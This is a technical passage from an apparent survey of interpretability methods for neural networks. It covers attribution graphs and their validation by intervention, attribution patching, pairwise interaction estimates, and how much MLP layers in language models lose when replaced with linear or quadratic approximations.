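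They describe three other limits. The graph does not explain error constants, which made up almost all the nodes for one deliberately garbled prompt. It also leaves out inactive features by default, although an answer can depend on one feature suppressing another. For example, features for a familiar name suppress features that would make Haiku decline to answer. The transcoder may also produce the right activations by a different mechanism from the model's own.

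### Checking the graph by intervention

To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. Haiku normally answers 95 for 36 + 59, and the graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer to 98, which has the wrong final digit but the right tens digit. This fits the separate paths in the graph. However, suppressing features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, and the graph doesn't obviously predict the final 1.

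Some successful interventions are weak evidence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their procedure nearly forces direct edges to pass the test, because it measures the same fixed weights that define the edges. A more informative test is whether the effect continues to features further along the path. Over 20 prompts, the graph's prediction of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

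They also applied the same changes to the substitute and the original model. One layer later, the changes in activity had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These tests froze the attention weights in both models, so the agreement would probably be lower if those weights could change. The researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its value, rather than to zero, to change the model's answer. They take this as a sign that the features capture the mechanisms incompletely.

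The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs and lets users set features to chosen values, so anyone with a suitable model and transcoder can run similar checks.

### Cheap rankings and what they miss

A linear attribution can be useful without being accurate for every component. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank all the components, then patch the top ones exactly, so an overrated component adds only one unnecessary measurement. In Pythia-12B, this method found the most important components with far fewer runs than testing components in random order. It was only somewhat less effective for two unrelated passages of text than for carefully matched prompts.

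In later work on Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues replaced the largest linear estimates with exact effects until the total error fell below 1 per cent of the total effect. In each layer of 14,336 neurons, this took 32 measurements for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for identifying the recipient in a sentence, and 5,664 for completing facts. The linear estimates were therefore nearly sufficient for subject–verb agreement, but much less so for completing facts.

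The filter is less effective at catching underrated components, because nobody checks them. To bound the effects they might have missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and apply a statistical test. But this test can also miss redundant components. When both inputs of an OR are on, removing either one alone has no effect, so exact patching and the gradient both give each input zero importance. Patching a random subset reveals their effect only if the subset contains both. If each component enters a subset with probability $p$, including one OR input lowers the average response by only $p$.

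For OR and AND, a test that takes less compute is to take the gradient at the baseline as well. At (0, 0), both slopes are 1 for OR and 0 for AND, the reverse of their values at (1, 1). In a language model, this means swapping the roles of the two prompts, which takes one more backward pass. If the two estimates differ greatly, the response is nonlinear, but we can't tell from this which components interact or whether the curvature comes from a single component.

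### The cost of pairs

To measure an interaction exactly, a researcher has to patch the two components together as well as separately. With $n$ components there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about 103 million for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Testing only pairs among the 100 components with the largest single effects would take 4,950 joint patches, but it would miss most OR pairs.

Estimating interactions from second derivatives takes less computation. For two components with changes $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the estimated interaction is $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, where $H_{ij}$ contains the mixed second derivatives. Zhang and Wang say that measuring all the interactions among $n$ components takes on the order of $n^2$ Hessian-vector products, the calculations behind their correction. But $n$ products should be enough, because if each component's change is scaled by its own number, one product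 gives that component's interactions with all the others. There would still be $n^2$ numbers to store and interpret.

Taking these derivatives at a single point leads to the saturation problem again. For AND, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, which matches the interaction of +1. For OR, it is 0 at (1, 1), because the function bends at $a + b = 1$, not at that point.

Integrated Hessians, which Zhang and Wang include in their comparisons, avoids this by applying integrated gradients twice, so that each input's contribution is divided among all the inputs. The two cross terms add up to +0.5 for AND and about −0.35 for OR. These sums are smaller in magnitude than the true interactions because the method assigns part of the joint effect to the inputs individually, but their signs are correct and distinguish the two units, which integrated gradients could not do.

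Attribution graphs need pairwise terms most in attention. Before the softmax, an attention score is a sum of products between features at the query's position and features at the key's position, so a researcher could attribute it exactly to pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest doing this to explain the attention weights, which their method currently freezes, but warn that complexity would grow quadratically. With about 100 active features at each position, a single score in one attention head would have about 10,000 terms.

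## Replacing units with linear approximations

A single attention score can have thousands of pairwise terms, so it would help to know beforehand whether a unit's nonlinear behaviour matters to the network. The most direct test is to remove that behaviour and measure how much worse the network performs. A researcher records the unit's inputs and outputs, fits the best linear approximation $w \cdot x + b$ and puts it in the unit's place, which removes only the nonlinear remainder. The same test works for a whole layer, with a matrix instead of $w$.

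### Variance explained and function preserved

The share of variance a linear fit explains can be a poor guide to what the network loses, because later layers may depend on the part the fit leaves out.

For units A and B from earlier, $\max(0, a+b)$ and $\max(0, a) + \max(0, b)$, the linear fits each explain 73 per cent of the variance on Gaussian inputs. If a later unit adds their outputs, the linear replacements still explain 77 per cent of the variance in the sum. But if the later unit subtracts A from B, the replacements remove all the variation it responded to. The two linear fits differ only by a constant, so the unit receives 0.23 whatever the input.

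Variance can be just as misleading in a language model. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a test on a model with 768 dimensions, in which only eight directions carried 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. Keeping just those eight raised the model's perplexity from 47 to 3,441. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 47 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 47 equally likely tokens.)

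A linear replacement can also preserve performance because the layer does little. A transformer layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so a model may keep working without it. If deleting the layer barely hurts performance, a linear replacement will barely hurt it either, and this result doesn't show that the layer is linear. The performance drop from a linear replacement is therefore more informative when compared with the drop from deletion.

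### How much linearity comes from the residual stream

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the residual stream before and after each layer in models such as GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors before and after a layer, with one row per token, centred and scaled so that the squares of all the entries add up to 1. Their linearity score is

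$$1 - \min_A \|XA - Y\|^2$$

which is the share of variance that the best linear map explains. The scores were close to 1 in every model they tested, and the headline figure is 0.99.

Much of this comes from the residual connection. Suppose a layer's update has no linear part and only 1 per cent as much variance as the incoming stream. The best linear map then copies the stream, and the score is $1/1.01$, or about 0.99. If the researcher subtracts the incoming stream from the layer's output before fitting, the score for the same layer is 0.

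Razzhigaev and colleagues themselves found that each layer's contribution is small compared with the stream, and that the scores dropped significantly once they subtracted the previous layer's values. So the 0.99 score mostly reflects how little a layer changes the stream. They did find some useful linear structure in the updates, because replacing pruned layers with linear maps trained to imitate the originals raised perplexity less than pruning alone. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), which applies the score to models that handle images as well as text, also considers linearity without the residual.

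Measurements of the updates alone give much more varied results. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that linear maps explained 40 to 70 per cent of the variance in the contributions of MLP layers in the language model BERT. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured all 12 MLP layers in each of three small language models. The variance explained ranged from 99.6 per cent in the third layer of GPT-2 to 22 per cent in its ninth.

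GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, but a linear map explains 95 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's second MLP layer and only 45 per cent in Pythia's. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and not a product of the architecture. The comparison rules out the activation function as the explanation, but the architectures differ in other ways, since Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel and GPT-2 computes them one after the other. Razzhigaev and colleagues provide better evidence that training matters, because they fine-tuned models without changing the architecture. With the residual removed, linearity rose after fine-tuning in all seven models on all four tasks, although some increases were tiny.

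The fitting method can also distort these figures. Whipp trained a linear layer by gradient descent to imitate GPT-2's second MLP layer. After 3,000 steps, the trained layer explained only about 25 per cent of the variance, while the exact least-squares solution explained 95 per cent. Gradient descent was very slow because some directions in the activations vary far more than others. Stopping at 3,000 steps would have made a nearly linear layer look strongly nonlinear.

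### What the replacement costs

Whipp also put the linear maps into the models, without any retraining, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | MLP layer | Variance explained | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Second | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 | Eleventh | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | Second | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m | Eleventh | 0.86 | 12 |
| llama-160m | Second | 0.47 | 19 |
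| llama-160m | Eleventh | 0.56 | 8.8 |

Within each model, replacing the layer with the better fit raised perplexity less. This relationship did not hold across models. Replacing a Pythia layer with 86 per cent of its variance explained raised perplexity more than replacing a llama layer with 56 per cent. This may be partly because the models start from different perplexities, so an increase of 10 does not mean the same thing in each.

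Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced MLP layers with linear approximations, one at a time, in six GPT-2 and Pythia models. The increase in perplexity ranged from 0.38 per cent for one layer of GPT-2 Large to 513 per cent for the first layer of Pythia-2.8B. In four of the models, replacing some middle layers raised perplexity by less than 4 per cent. Balogh says this is true of all six, but the smallest increases among the layers tested were 8.6 per cent in Pythia-160M and 7.4 per cent in Pythia-1B.

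In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 with a linear approximation worsened performance by only 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. In the smaller GPT-2 that Whipp measured, linear maps fitted the middle layers worst. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if much of the nonlinear variance in those layers has little effect on the output.

Replacing a unit with a linear approximation can barely change the average loss yet have a large effect on a few tokens, and those rare cases may be the ones an interpretability researcher wants to explain. Suppose a replacement makes no difference for 99 tokens out of 100 but divides the probability of the correct token by 2.7 for the remaining one. The average loss rises by about 0.01 nats and perplexity by about 1 per cent.

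Balogh found a skewed distribution of this kind. For most tokens, the linear map did about as well as the MLP, while a small minority accounted for much of the loss in performance. Balogh trained a simple classifier to choose between the two for each token. It could send 25 to 56 per cent of tokens in GPT-2 through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1 per cent, although it was only slightly better than chance at predicting which tokens needed the MLP.

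Balogh found no evidence that a fixed list of words always needs the nonlinear computation. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which a linear approximation worked poorly in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared often enough in other articles, it still worked poorly for only 47, and the correlation between how poorly it worked for each token in the two sets was 0.04. Some of these measurements are averages over as few as ten occurrences, so noise would lower the correlation.

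Replacements that do little damage individually can also do a lot of damage together. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that replacing the last block of Mistral 7B, including its attention, with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, and the variance explained fell from 94 to 60 per cent along the way. The errors add up in the residual stream, and each replacement also changes the inputs to later blocks, whose linear maps were not the best fit for those changed inputs. A layer can therefore look almost linear in the original network but not in a modified one.

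### What a quadratic adds

If a linear map is not enough, the next step is to allow products of inputs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best linear and quadratic approximations of an MLP directly from its weights, assuming Gaussian inputs or a mixture of Gaussians. For an output with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_i v_i\, \varphi(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

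Stein's lemma gives the best linear weights for Gaussian inputs:

$$w_{\text{fit}} = \sum_i v_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big]\, w_i$$

If $\varphi$ is a rectifier, the average slope is the fraction of inputs for which the hidden unit is active. The formula is therefore the earlier sum of expanded weights, with each path weighted by how often it is active. For $|a|$ with inputs of mean 1 and variance 1, the positive path is active 84 per cent of the time and the negative path 16 per cent, which gives $0.84 - 0.16 = 0.68$, the fitted slope in the earlier table.

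Belrose and Rigg applied the method to a network with one hidden layer, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the outputs. The linear approximation got sharply worse between training steps 500 and 1,000 and kept getting worse until about step 4,000, while the quadratic one hardly changed. The network seems to have learned mostly linear features first and then added products of pixel values.

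They also measured behaviour with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the network and its approximation assign to the ten digits. The overall pattern was the same, except during the first few hundred steps. In those steps the unexplained variance fell, as if the network were becoming simpler, but the KL divergence did not.

Belrose and Rigg also used the linear approximation to attack the original network. Because the approximation has ten outputs, it depends on only ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values. They removed these directions from the test images, starting with the most influential. Removing four brought the network's accuracy below 50 per cent, and removing all ten left it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. The accuracies of the linear and quadratic approximations fell at about the same rate as the network's.

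This is strong evidence that the linear approximation finds directions the network needs, but not that the network uses them linearly. Removing the direction (1, 1) from the inputs to unit A makes its response zero for every input, even though A is a rectifier and therefore nonlinear. The test is more informative about directions that the linear fit misses. Unit B would still respond to $a - b$ after the same removal, so a network that relied heavily on such directions should have kept some of its accuracy, but almost none remained on MNIST.

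Adding quadratic terms can't worsen the fit on the inputs used for fitting, but it can worsen the fit on unusual inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, the best linear approximation of $\max(0, a)$ is $0.40 + 0.5a$, and the best quadratic approximation is $0.20 + 0.5a + 0.20a^2$. At $a = -6$, the true response is 0, while the linear approximation gives −2.6 and the quadratic gives about 4.4. Language model activations include some very large values, so such errors could matter in practice.

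For language models, Whipp added a small bilinear term to the best linear map for each of the 36 MLP layers. The added term explained less than 1 per cent more of the variance in most layers, and at most 13 per cent more. Layers with a larger nonlinear remainder did not benefit more. Whipp takes this to mean that the remainder is higher-order or spread over many interactions.

The second of these explanations needs ruling out first, because the bilinear term had a rank of only 16, while each MLP layer in llama-160m has 3,072 gated neurons that each compute their own product. A full quadratic might explain much more, as it did on MNIST, but it would need 295,296 products for 768 inputs. Whipp's result shows that no small set of products accounts for most of the remainder, so decomposing these layers into a few interactions, as Pearce and colleagues did for digits, would probably fail.

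### What retraining hides

All the performance losses described so far were measured in networks whose other weights stayed fixed. Lindsey and colleagues ran a replacement test with retraining on their most linear image networks, in which they report that linear fits explained about 90% of the variance in the second layer. That layer did not separate object categories well, but the next layer did, and they wanted to know whether the next layer's separation depended on the small nonlinear part of the second layer's response.

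They replaced the first two layers with the best single linear filter, froze it and retrained the rest of the network. The next layer still separated the categories much better than the first layer of a network trained directly on images. They conclude that the linear part of the processing is crucial, and suggest that it works mainly by whitening the image, which reduces correlations between neighbouring pixels.

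The test shows that a linear filter is enough if the later layers can adapt to it, but not that the original network made no use of the nonlinear remainder. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, s)$ and a later unit relies on the result. For standard Gaussian $s$, the linear replacement is $0.5s + 0.40$. A retrained network can subtract 0.40, double the result and apply a rectifier, which restores $\max(0, s)$ exactly, so the nonlinearity has only moved to a later layer. The replacement also passes on the negative values of $s$, which the original unit set to zero, so the retrained network could perform better than the original.

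Testing without retraining can exaggerate the importance of the remainder, whereas retraining can hide it. Without retraining, the later layers receive values they never received in training, such as negative outputs from what used to be a rectifier, and may fail for that reason alone. This test is still more relevant to explaining a particular trained network, because retraining produces a different network.

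Retraining also needs a control, because extra training can itself lower perplexity. Balogh replaced four MLP layers of GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps and trained the rest of the model on 118 million tokens, which gave a perplexity 10.2 per cent lower than the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no layers replaced, lowered perplexity by 14.8 per cent, so the linearised model was about 5 per cent worse than one that had only had more training. A gated version did better than both, lowering perplexity by 17.3 per cent. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear MLPs in these layers were "actively harmful", but the gate keeps the MLP for some tokens, so this result supports using the MLP selectively rather than removing it.

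A network trained without the nonlinearity from the start has even more opportunity to compensate. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training a small Llama-style model without the activation function in its MLP layers raised perplexity only from 41.9 to 43.2. Because these layers are gated, they were still bilinear without the activation function, so removing it is a much weaker test than replacing the layer with a linear map.

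### Changing the neuron instead of its inputs

A linear replacement keeps a unit's best filter and removes the rest of its behaviour. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) asked whether a good choice of inputs helps less when the neuron can do more.

Adorante and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, to recognise spoken digits and filmed gestures. In some networks, each neuron received a meaningful group of inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies or a single direction of motion, while in others it received a random group of about the same size. Each neuron contained a small network and several memory units, and the researchers varied the number of these units to make the neurons more or less capable.

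For gestures, meaningful inputs improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points with 3 memory units, 7.1 with 8, 7.4 with 13 and 2.5 with 21. The benefit grew up to 13 units but was smallest for the most capable neurons, those with 21. For spoken digits, it was about 1 point with 3 or 5 memory units and close to zero with 8 or 10, and none of these differences was statistically significant. In separate runs with 5 memory units and a different stopping rule for training, the benefit was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the training procedure mattered about as much as the neurons did.

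Adorante and colleagues conclude that the value of structured inputs depends on how expressive the neurons are. The gesture results give this some support, at least at the upper end of the range. But they do not show that the value of a given filter depends on the nonlinearity after it, because the experiment fixed only which inputs each neuron received, and the weights were learned in training. Adding memory units also enlarged the network inside each neuron, so memory and nonlinear capacity increased together. Separating their effects would require freezing the input weights and the number of memory units, and changing only the function that follows.
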